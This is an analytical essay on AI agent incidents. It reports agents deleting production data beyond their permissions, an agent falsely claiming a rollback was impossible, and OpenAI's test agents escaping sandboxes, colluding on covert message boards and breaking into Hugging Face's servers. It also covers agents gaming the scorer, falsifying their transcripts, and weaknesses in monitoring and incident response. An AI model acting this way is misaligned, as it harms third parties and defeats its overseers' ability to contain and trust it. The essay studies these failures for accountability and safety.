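### Whether a person would have done the same

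Amazon's argument is about what a tool could do with the engineer's permissions, but the cause also depends on what the tool was likely to do with them. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if someone has written that step into it, while Kiro, according to the newspaper's sources, came up with the step itself. Engineers do sometimes delete and rebuild an environment, especially a test copy, so the plan was not absurd. There isn't enough public evidence to apply the substitution test and say whether another engineer would have done this to a live service. Amazon could give Kiro the same problem many times and count how often it deletes the environment, but it has published no such test.

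The engineer's share of the blame depends on whether Kiro asked for approval before acting. Amazon told the Financial Times that by default Kiro requests authorisation "before taking any action". Kiro's documentation supports this only in part, at least in the versions available after the outage. The documentation page *Autopilot*, updated in May 2026, describes a default mode in which the agent can edit files and run commands without asking at each step. But according to another page, the agent needs approval before running any command unless the user has put that command on a trusted list. If the engineer read a request to delete a live environment and approved it, "user error" is a fairer description than Amazon's critics allow. If the engineer had trusted such commands in advance, the mistake was more like the inattention of someone relying on automation that usually works.

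That sort of inattention appears to be common. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96 percent did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48 percent always checked it before adding it to a project. However, the company behind the survey sells a code-checking tool, and the question was about code rather than live commands. Amazon had also set a target for 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and closely tracked adoption. Nobody has shown that the target influenced anyone in December, but an investigator using CAST would ask whether it did.

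Amazon made a similar argument in March 2026, after a series of outages on its shopping site. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal briefing note that listed, among the contributing factors, new uses of generative AI whose safeguards were "not yet fully established". According to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, the newspaper later reported that a reference to AI-assisted changes had disappeared from the document before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI, that its cause was "unrelated to AI", and that none had involved AI-written code. In the one case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

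AI seems to be part of the cause if the engineer got the bad advice from an AI tool. The outdated page could have misled a human reader too, but someone who opened it might have noticed its age. Amazon's statement went further than the one about Kiro in one respect, admitting that the company's systems had let the mistake spread too widely.

### Replit's deleted database

Five months before the Kiro outage, Replit had handled a similar failure very differently. Replit hosts software and sells an agent that writes it. In July 2025 the agent deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr.AI, during his 12-day coding experiment with it, despite a code freeze he had declared, which is an instruction to change nothing. In comments quoted by The Stack, Lemkin accepted that Replit was a tool "with flaws like every tool" but asked how anyone could use it for live software if it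 ignored all orders.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, treated the loss as something his company should have prevented. In a post reproduced by NDTV, he wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem. His staff began rolling out an automatic separation between development databases, where the agent works, and production databases that weekend. He also announced better ways of undoing changes and a mode in which the agent can only plan, according to Fortune (2025).

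Replit and Amazon both responded mainly by limiting access, although Replit apologised and Amazon blamed a user. One reason for the difference may be that Replit had built the setup that let its agent reach live data, so it could hardly blame a customer for it. In Amazon's case, the user, the maker of the agent and the owner of the damaged service were all part of the same company.

The agent's own statements were unreliable. It told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. Replit attributed the false claim to "hallucination", according to SFist (2025).

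### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, a small firm that makes booking software for car rental companies, lost its production database on 24 April 2026, the date in the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* entry. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. He described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login problem stopped it. It found an access token, which works like a password, in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. When people came to collect their cars the next morning, the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

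Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane presented this answer as a confession. The record of what the agent did is better evidence than its explanation, because a model's explanation is more text generated in answer to a question, and Replit's agent had already shown how wrong such text can be.

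Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that did not work, and Railway for deleting data without confirmation, keeping backups with the original and issuing tokens with unlimited permissions. He deferred the question of the model's responsibility to a later article. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a public statement when The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* appeared. Many people online blamed Crane instead. The headline of Baba Aissa (2026), *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), comes from one such reaction.

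Railway's account was the most useful, though the company also had a product to defend. In Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company explained that its system had treated the agent's request like one from any automated script. This matches Amazon's argument. But Abdelwahab added that agents follow instructions more loosely than people do, often miss the difference between test and production, and tend to carry on after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. He also accepted some of the blame on Railway's behalf. Tokens with narrower permissions did exist, contrary to what Crane had written, but Railway's process for creating a token made the most powerful kind the easiest to get. Deletions through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but deletions by the route the agent used took effect immediately. Railway added the delay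 to that route and recovered all the data.

The PocketOS case is better evidence than the Kiro outage against Amazon's argument that any tool could have done the same. That argument assumes that a tool's permissions are fixed before it starts work. A normal script fails if the token its author gave it doesn't work, but the PocketOS agent looked for another one. Nothing published suggests that Kiro did anything similar, since it seems to have used only the permissions of the engineer running it.

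Amazon's argument also fits another case well. In September 2026 a developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to test repairs on copies of files without changing the originals. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the test area contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the developer's working files. The agent followed the pointers while cleaning up and deleted 48,218 of those files in under two minutes. A simple clean-up script that did not recognise the pointers could have done the same. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributed the loss to this technical fault, while Reddit users mostly blamed the developer for neglecting basic precautions.

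Crane and Amazon both locate the problem in access controls. Crane concluded that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that tokens and confirmation steps have to enforce the limits. The two disagree about who is responsible for getting those controls right. Amazon's wording puts the responsibility on the user, while Crane puts it on the companies that sell the tools and host the data. Both have a point, because a user can choose a narrower token, but only if the seller offers one and makes clear what it does.

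### Liability and reputation

Calling the Kiro outage user error did not shift the loss to a customer, because the user worked for Amazon. But Amazon also sells Kiro, and if a customer's agent deleted a live service using the customer's own permissions, the same reasoning would leave the customer with the loss. In Kiro's documentation, Amazon already advises users never to switch off all approval requests in production, and to use credentials with minimal permissions if they switch them off elsewhere. A customer who followed this advice and still lost data would have a much stronger complaint than one who ignored it, and "user error" would be a poor answer to that complaint.

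Companies have a legal reason to fix more than they admit. In US courts, a claimant generally cannot use a later repair to prove negligence, but can use the company's own statements against it. Crane had already contacted lawyers when he published his account. Masad's apology was legally riskier than Amazon's denial, though it probably did more to reassure customers unsure whether to trust the product.

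In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026), Corey Quinn, a consultant who advises companies on their AWS bills, argues that reputation explains Amazon's reaction. He credits AWS with owning up to ordinary outages very well. He could not recall it ever demanding a newspaper correction over one, yet Amazon published two rebuttals in three weeks once AI was involved. He concludes that the company is working harder to defend its AI than its engineers. The engineer in the December outage looks a little like someone in Elish's moral crumple zone, although Amazon did not publicly name anyone.

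The contrast Quinn draws is significant, but it could have arisen without bad faith on Amazon's part. Amazon was answering articles that blamed its AI, so it addressed whether AI was to blame. Many engineers would also look at permissions first. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at a healthcare technology company, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, with or without AI. An access setting is also easier to correct than a model's behaviour, which makes it tempting to stop looking for causes there.

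The articles did no obvious harm to Kiro's sales. Amazon reported that the number of developers using it more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, though nobody knows how fast it would have grown without the bad press. Not every record of the outage attributes it to "user error". The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists it as an AI system malfunction in *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026). An AI model generated that summary, and the OECD warns that it does not represent its official view.

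## OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Hugging Face had no part in the test, unlike the developers who lost data to coding agents they had chosen to run. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report in which it named many more causes than Amazon had for the Kiro outage. The report covers the software and the models in detail, but only briefly covers the employees who saw warnings and let the tests continue.

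### Warnings from May to July

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task requires an agent to find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a flag. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes with no direct internet connection and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, an internally hosted package service that downloaded software from the internet for them.

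According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began during training on 8 May, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. Nobody had meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried for a long time to get around the block, failed, and happened to leave a file in the package service. On 12 May another agent, which also lacked a file it needed, left a note there asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, so agents that were supposed to work separately were now using the service to exchange messages. They could do this without exploiting a software flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same credential for the service.

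By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the package service to reach the internet. At about the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents getting unauthorized internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team did next.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

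The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. Staff who investigated on 5 July found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. Staff took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the known flaw, reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software, and built a new copy of the service. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet through a different flaw, which JFrog had not known about.

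### The intrusion and its discovery

On 9 July an agent took control of an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running for a related hacking test, and the agents used it as a base. On 10 July another agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed online and shared them. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also copied credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, databases and staff messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. An unreleased research model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month, did some of it with reduced safeguards.

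Hugging Face counted about 17,600 agent actions, most of which failed, according to the summary of its technical timeline reprinted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or the related test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, was struck that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud systems was only simulated.

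Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) openly states that two flaws in how it processed uploaded datasets let the agents in. The company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend response had been too slow. Safety rules in commercial AI models blocked some of its attempts to analyse the attack, so it used an open-weight Chinese model instead.

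OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity in the company's network. That day, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool. Staff shut down the ExploitGym runs and, on 20 July, found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. When they warned Hugging Face, it replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's package service during its investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

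### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI attributes much of the escape to software flaws that nobody had known about. Not knowing about a flaw excuses not repairing it, but is a weak excuse for letting so much depend on a single program. OpenAI more or less accepts this, writing that no single control "should ever be assumed to be fully robust". The shared credential was a latent condition and a more ordinary mistake. It let agents in unrelated runs read each other's notes and gave them the starting point for the takeover in June. But OpenAI removed it before the tests resumed, and the agents built another message board without it, so it explains the events of May and June better than those of July.

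According to the report, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the test's creators had suggested that some might be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. This is good evidence that being stuck drove agents to the board, but weaker evidence about why they attacked Hugging Face, because most of them had an answer by then.

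That detail comes from OpenAI's blog post of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. From reading about ExploitGym online, they believed that the scoring would also check how they had found the flag, and many kept attacking Hugging Face for days to get past that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so the continued attacks did not improve their scores. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups OpenAI asked to examine the agents' behaviour, likewise concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face had inferred from logs it recovered that the agents came to steal the solutions, and OpenAI's technical report also mostly describes a search for solutions. The agents' false belief about the scoring deserves more prominence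 among the causes than the report gives it.

OpenAI's findings about training are more damaging to the company. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website offered no way to set one, so the agent took full control of its machine to change the time. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common. OpenAI reviewed old chains of thought and found that this sort of probing had increased during one of the training runs behind the main research model.

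The published graph covers only part of one training run, and OpenAI writes that the rewards "may have contributed" to what the model did later. A stronger test would be to train a similar model without those rewards and give it ExploitGym, but OpenAI has not reported doing this. Still, the rewards probably made some difference. Training seems to have taught the model to break in when the normal route was closed, much as the operators at Three Mile Island had learned the wrong lesson from their training. OpenAI discusses this under "Lessons for Alignment" as a fact about the models, but the company designed the tasks and gave out the rewards.

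OpenAI also chose to train the main model to be "highly persistent and diligent", and it allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks the models carried that habit into settings where the tool was turned off.

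Messages from other agents could overcome an agent's doubts. One agent recognised that running its code at Hugging Face would be unauthorised, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. But some agents read the same board and left. One called what it saw "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't." So being stuck on a hard task and finding the board did not force an agent to join in. An explanation based only on the setup would leave out this variation, which is a reason to include the model's own tendencies.

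OpenAI adds in the blog post that it had not applied its customer safeguards to these tests. It was already using automated monitors to read the chain of thought in many training runs and in most of its staff's coding work, but it did not use them in these tests. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks the systems around it during ExploitGym, and found that the rate "can drop over 100x" with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. OpenAI describes a similar result for its coding product as preliminary, and "can" may mean the best case, but a drop of roughly that size would still make the instructions a major cause. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether anyone had told the agents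 to stay inside the sandbox.

### "A rare and unexpected confluence of events"

OpenAI sums up the incident as misaligned behaviour in "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The three events it lists are impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other models away from their goals.

The word "unexpected" is hard to defend. ExploitGym's creators had warned about the tasks, OpenAI had trained for the persistence, and its staff had seen the message board in late May and again on 27 June. The combination of tasks, persistence and message board may well have been unexpected, at least in May, but it had already occurred once by July.

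The word "rare" is easier to defend. OpenAI reviewed millions of training and test runs and found improvised message channels in only a few, and it has found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. But a company that runs millions of attempts should expect some events that are unlikely in any single attempt. The restart on 7 July was also close to an accidental experiment in whether the behavior would recur. Despite the repairs, the agents regained internet access and a board within two days.

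Later disclosures also suggest that the Hugging Face intrusion was exceptional for its scale rather than for the type of behaviour involved. By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about misaligned activity by its models during training and testing, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). This activity included getting past access controls, using exposed credentials and posting material on other people's websites.

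All three events on OpenAI's list are about tasks and agents. The list omits the missing monitors, the advice of 27 June and the decision to restart on 7 July, all of which OpenAI describes elsewhere. Including them makes the incident look much less like bad luck, because several of what Reason's Swiss cheese model calls holes in the defences had been open for weeks.

### What hindsight excuses

OpenAI's technical report says that, in hindsight, some early warning signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, called this verdict "careful". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was blunter, reporting that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" the signs.

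The blog post has almost the same sentence, but it says the signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, which admits a failing. The longer, more official document says only that they "could" have. The post adds that weaknesses in how OpenAI responded to early warnings and passed them on "also contributed to this incident". The wording may differ only because different people edited the two documents, but someone who read just the official one would miss the clearer admission.

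Some allowance for hindsight is fair, because nobody knew on 27 June that agents would break into another company two weeks later. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an engineer on call that day could have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working.

Staff had reason to act even without foreseeing the intrusion into Hugging Face. The internet access that a team noticed in late May was already a containment failure. The responders on 27 June correctly worked out what the agents were doing, but they seem to have had no rule that agents moving through the company's network must be stopped. By 5 July, staff knew that agents had taken control of the package service, yet the tests resumed two days later with the same kind of service inside the sandbox.

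The warnings also failed to reach the right people, much as the warnings about Davis-Besse had. OpenAI writes that the message board's existence was "not apparent to leaders" responsible for detection and response on 5 and 6 July. The on-call responders had identified it about a week earlier, and another team had seen it in May.

Missing the warning in May may also have affected what the model learned. OpenAI says the main research model was trained while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. If someone had halted the training in late May, the model might have learned less about exploiting either. OpenAI discusses the training under alignment and the warnings under incident response, so it never connects the two. The connection is unproven, but it is the best argument against treating the model's behaviour and the company's response as separate causes.

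### Questions left for a separate review

OpenAI says its report focuses on technical lessons, and that it is separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing. The report therefore leaves out most of what a CAST investigator would want to know about the staff's thinking. It gives no reason for the advice on 27 June. It doesn't say whether the on-call staff could have halted a run themselves or could only recommend halting it. It also doesn't say who approved the restart on 7 July.

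Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains no employee's reasoning. He also writes that, on several occasions, a team saw the message board and decided not to intervene or tell its superiors. OpenAI's report supports this only for 27 June. For late May, OpenAI writes only that a team saw the activity. That team may have reported it to someone who then did nothing, which would matter a good deal in assigning responsibility.

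OpenAI's account also omits schedules. The main model was not for sale, which makes a release deadline a less likely explanation, but OpenAI was also testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July. Published material neither shows nor rules out that the release date affected the restart. OpenAI now promises round-the-clock alerts, but does not say how many people were on duty in June and July. By OpenAI's dates, all three alerts arrived on weekends (Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July), one of them a holiday weekend.

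The outside investigation did not fill these gaps, because Redwood Research lists OpenAI's own investigation process and planned fixes as out of scope. The technical report at least states its stop rule, but the rule is convenient for OpenAI because it postpones questions about the company's managers.

### How the explanation changed after July

OpenAI's first notice, on 21 July, was much simpler. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment", that the models had found an unknown software flaw, and that they were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and went to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. This account focuses on the models' behaviour, with the software flaw as an added cause. OpenAI did not mention the warnings in May and June or the outage.

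The notice came only a day after OpenAI had connected its agents to the intrusion, too soon for a full investigation. But some of its staff had known for two weeks that agents in a hacking test had taken over the package service, which made "highly isolated" a poor description of the sandbox. The notice also said that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which was true of the activity on 19 July. But Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion into its own systems six days earlier, as the notice acknowledged, and OpenAI learned of the connection largely by comparing evidence with Hugging Face.

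OpenAI released further details in stages. On 28 July it added seven bullet points, in which it named the package service and disclosed that agents had used accounts on four other services. It also said that no models planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the bullet points with Hugging Face's 23 pages. In August OpenAI reported that a research model from the same family as Astra, its next public model, had joined the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Both statements about its models can be true, but the first was more reassuring without the second. OpenAI described the message board at a security conference on 5 August, and three weeks later the technical report added the rewards in training and the advice of 27 June.

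OpenAI's September page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, says that the company first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" and has since understood that models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" drove it. This short account again focuses on the models and omits OpenAI's August admission that it had responded weakly to warnings.

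Unlike Amazon, which defended its AI by blaming a user, OpenAI blamed its own models. This admission gave customers little reason to distrust the products they use, because the model that did most of the damage was never for sale and, OpenAI stresses, customers' versions have safeguards that these agents lacked.

### The plan of action

OpenAI's plan has four parts:

| Part | Main changes | Problem addressed |
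|---|---|---|
| Security and containment | Fewer routes to the internet, several independent barriers around each sandbox, regular automated attacks on OpenAI's own defences | Unknown flaws and shared services |
| Monitoring | Automated reading of the chain of thought in training and tests where advanced models use tools, with serious alerts sent to staff at any hour | Tests that nobody was watching closely |
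| Alignment | Rewards for stopping safely when a task is broken, training to distrust unauthorised instructions, set thresholds for intervening in a training run | Reward hacking, persistence and messages between agents |
| Incident response | Rules for when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart | Warnings that led to no action |

As with Amazon, the repairs address more than the causes listed in the official summary. In the fourth part, OpenAI promises to "clarify decision rights" for pausing or ending a run, which would be unnecessary if those rights had been clear in June. None of the three events in OpenAI's "confluence" would require this change.

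OpenAI gave up a good deal of research time and let its schedules slip after the incident, whatever part those schedules played before it. It shut down the main research model and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and Axios reported that the release of Astra was delayed.

The plan is weaker on faulty training tasks. OpenAI says that it already tries to repair them but cannot catch them all at the scale it works, so it plans to teach models to recognise a broken task and stop. That should help with tasks that staff miss, but it does not reduce the number of broken tasks, and it relies on the models to behave well in the same situation where they behaved badly. The plan also falls short of CAST's last step because it names no individuals and sets no completion dates. OpenAI's internal safety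 advisory group and a safety committee of its foundation's board are supposed to oversee the work.

OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the investigation used monitors that OpenAI had improved with the incident in mind, and a monitor adjusted after an event will probably detect that event. Besides, OpenAI did receive an alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue.

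A new rule about stopping may therefore matter more than better detection. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The 27 June alert was not false, so this rule would have required staff to pause the run if they had classed the alert as that severe. On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, the agents reached the 956 secrets at 14:43, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. A 30-minute limit would probably have protected those secrets if staff had known which run to stop, but they linked that alert to ExploitGym only later.

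## The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research

On 26 August, the day OpenAI published its technical report, three outside researchers published a 91-page report on the same agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains much more than OpenAI's report does about what the agents were trying to do, but almost nothing about what OpenAI's staff were doing at the time. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and worked on the inquiry as a METR contractor.

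### What OpenAI agreed to

The investigators expected to spend two days in OpenAI's offices at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought, and a copy of the agents' main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

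OpenAI set the period covered as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six concerned which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour.

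OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It cut some details of how it trained and used the main research model, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from chains of thought. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the main research model. The investigators could not run it, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told them its own researchers had no access either.

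The extra visits changed the report a great deal. During the first, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators took a random sample of messages and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. For 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they found only three of the writers. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, got a similar result and supplied a fuller set of about 1,200 transcripts for the last visit, in mid-August. The final collection covers just over 90 percent of what agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that the team discovered how far the agents had gone to falsify their records only on its second-to-last day. The report would have missed this if the inquiry had ended in July as planned.

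### What the agents wanted

About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, whose creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. If a similar share of the agents had impossible tasks, then several thousand did, and most of those never used the board. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined. Reaching the board therefore seems to have mattered more than having an impossible task. The comparison is rough, though, because most agents that stayed on the board were already looking for ways to cheat.

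Most of the agents wanted information from Hugging Face about the automated scorer. Cotra and Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* had assumed before the inquiry that they wanted the answer key, but the agents could work out the answer to any task within about four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), who summarised the findings for Redwood. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found some interest in the scorer in 97 of them, and some interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When it picked a main motive for each agent, only about 60 percent were after the scorer, and about 30 percent were after solutions or transcripts. The investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully.

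The agents falsely believed that the scorer would fail them for cheating, partly because they had read about ExploitGym. They had also been instructed to use only the intended weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI was not going to apply that penalty, and the warning probably strengthened the belief that kept the agents attacking. OpenAI does not mention the warning in its list of three unlucky events.

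The agents also knew that Hugging Face was off limits. In the transcripts they sampled, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had decided the attack was part of its task. One agent reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An innocent mistake is therefore a poor explanation for the attack, which was misalignment in the strict sense of a model knowingly acting against what its developers intend.

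Reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, explains why an agent would cheat on its own task. It explains less well why agents risked ruining their own chances by running experiments to get information for the others. Some of them thought the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose. But something else, such as the habit of cooperation that OpenAI had trained into its models, still seems necessary to explain the experiments.

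At least 96 agents, about 7 percent of those studied, made their transcripts misrepresent what had happened. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. But the investigators relied mainly on these transcripts as evidence and could not rule out subtler changes.

A search of all the transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and none that did. One noted that it had no user to notify, another decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead. A model-focused account would treat this silence as a defect of the model, while an investigator using CAST would ask whether OpenAI had given its agents any way to report a problem. Both views have merit, since the agents saw no easy way to reach a person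 but also did not look for one.

### How the scope limited the causes

The investigators could find causes only in the agents, their instructions and the test, because they asked only about those. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave the period investigated as 7 to 13 July, which describes the evidence better than the formal agreement does. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) contrasted this one-week focus with signs of trouble since May.

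However, the questions probably limited the investigation more than the dates did. The formal period included 27 June, when on-call staff advised against stopping the run, and 7 July, when the tests resumed. The report's only statement about the decision to resume is that OpenAI "gave approval to restart experiments". None of the seven questions covered who gave that approval or why. With the same questions, a period starting in May would have produced more information about the agents but none about their managers.

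The investigators came across several possible causes that they could not pursue because they were out of scope. An OpenAI researcher told them that training in collaboration might explain why agents took orders from one another, but the investigation did not cover training. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. A footnote says that these would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, but safeguards were also out of scope. Several researchers said that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, but the agreement excluded the question of whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

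In response to the question OpenAI added, the investigators concluded that ExploitGym had contributed, because impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. That conclusion is well supported, but a question about the test directs attention to whoever designed it. To their credit, the investigators also pointed out that OpenAI, in using the test, had chosen to launch tens of thousands of agents at once and let some run for days.

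At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all those the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but they do not know what it was. The attack had therefore already slowed considerably when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. If someone at OpenAI ended those runs, even for an unrelated reason, that partly explains why the damage was not worse.

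### Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts

The three investigators could not read all the transcripts in six days, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The same model ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of the work. Axios reported that Greenblatt used the term "slop-vestigation" for an inquiry that relied so much on AI analysis.

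The analysis agents made some ordinary errors. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A subtler problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

In one example from Wijk and colleagues, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and labelled the change as harmless. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not clearly describe the behaviour as malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved it. The investigators found no evidence that either analysis agent had understated the deception on purpose,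 but they were not confident that they would have noticed if GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them.

This bias weakens some findings more than others. The conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive people depends on GPT-5.6 Sol recognising deception, and the first search for deception missed the falsified transcripts. The finding that agents almost never considered telling a human is more reliable, because a bias in the agents' favour would be unlikely to make GPT-5.6 Sol overlook evidence that made them look better.

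An open-weight model, like the one Hugging Face used to analyse the intrusion, might have been less biased towards OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI could have run it on its own machines. But it would probably have been worse at the analysis, and it might have had the same bias.

### METR's framework for investigating incidents

METR published a proposal for investigations of this kind on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the proposal is for companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents misbehave, and for independent researchers to lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them in depth.

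Investigators would first establish what happened: which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have acted worse in other circumstances. They would then examine what caused the behaviour, including whether particular training runs had reinforced it, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but says narrower ones could give the public basic facts sooner.

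| Access METR asks for | What OpenAI granted |
|---|---|
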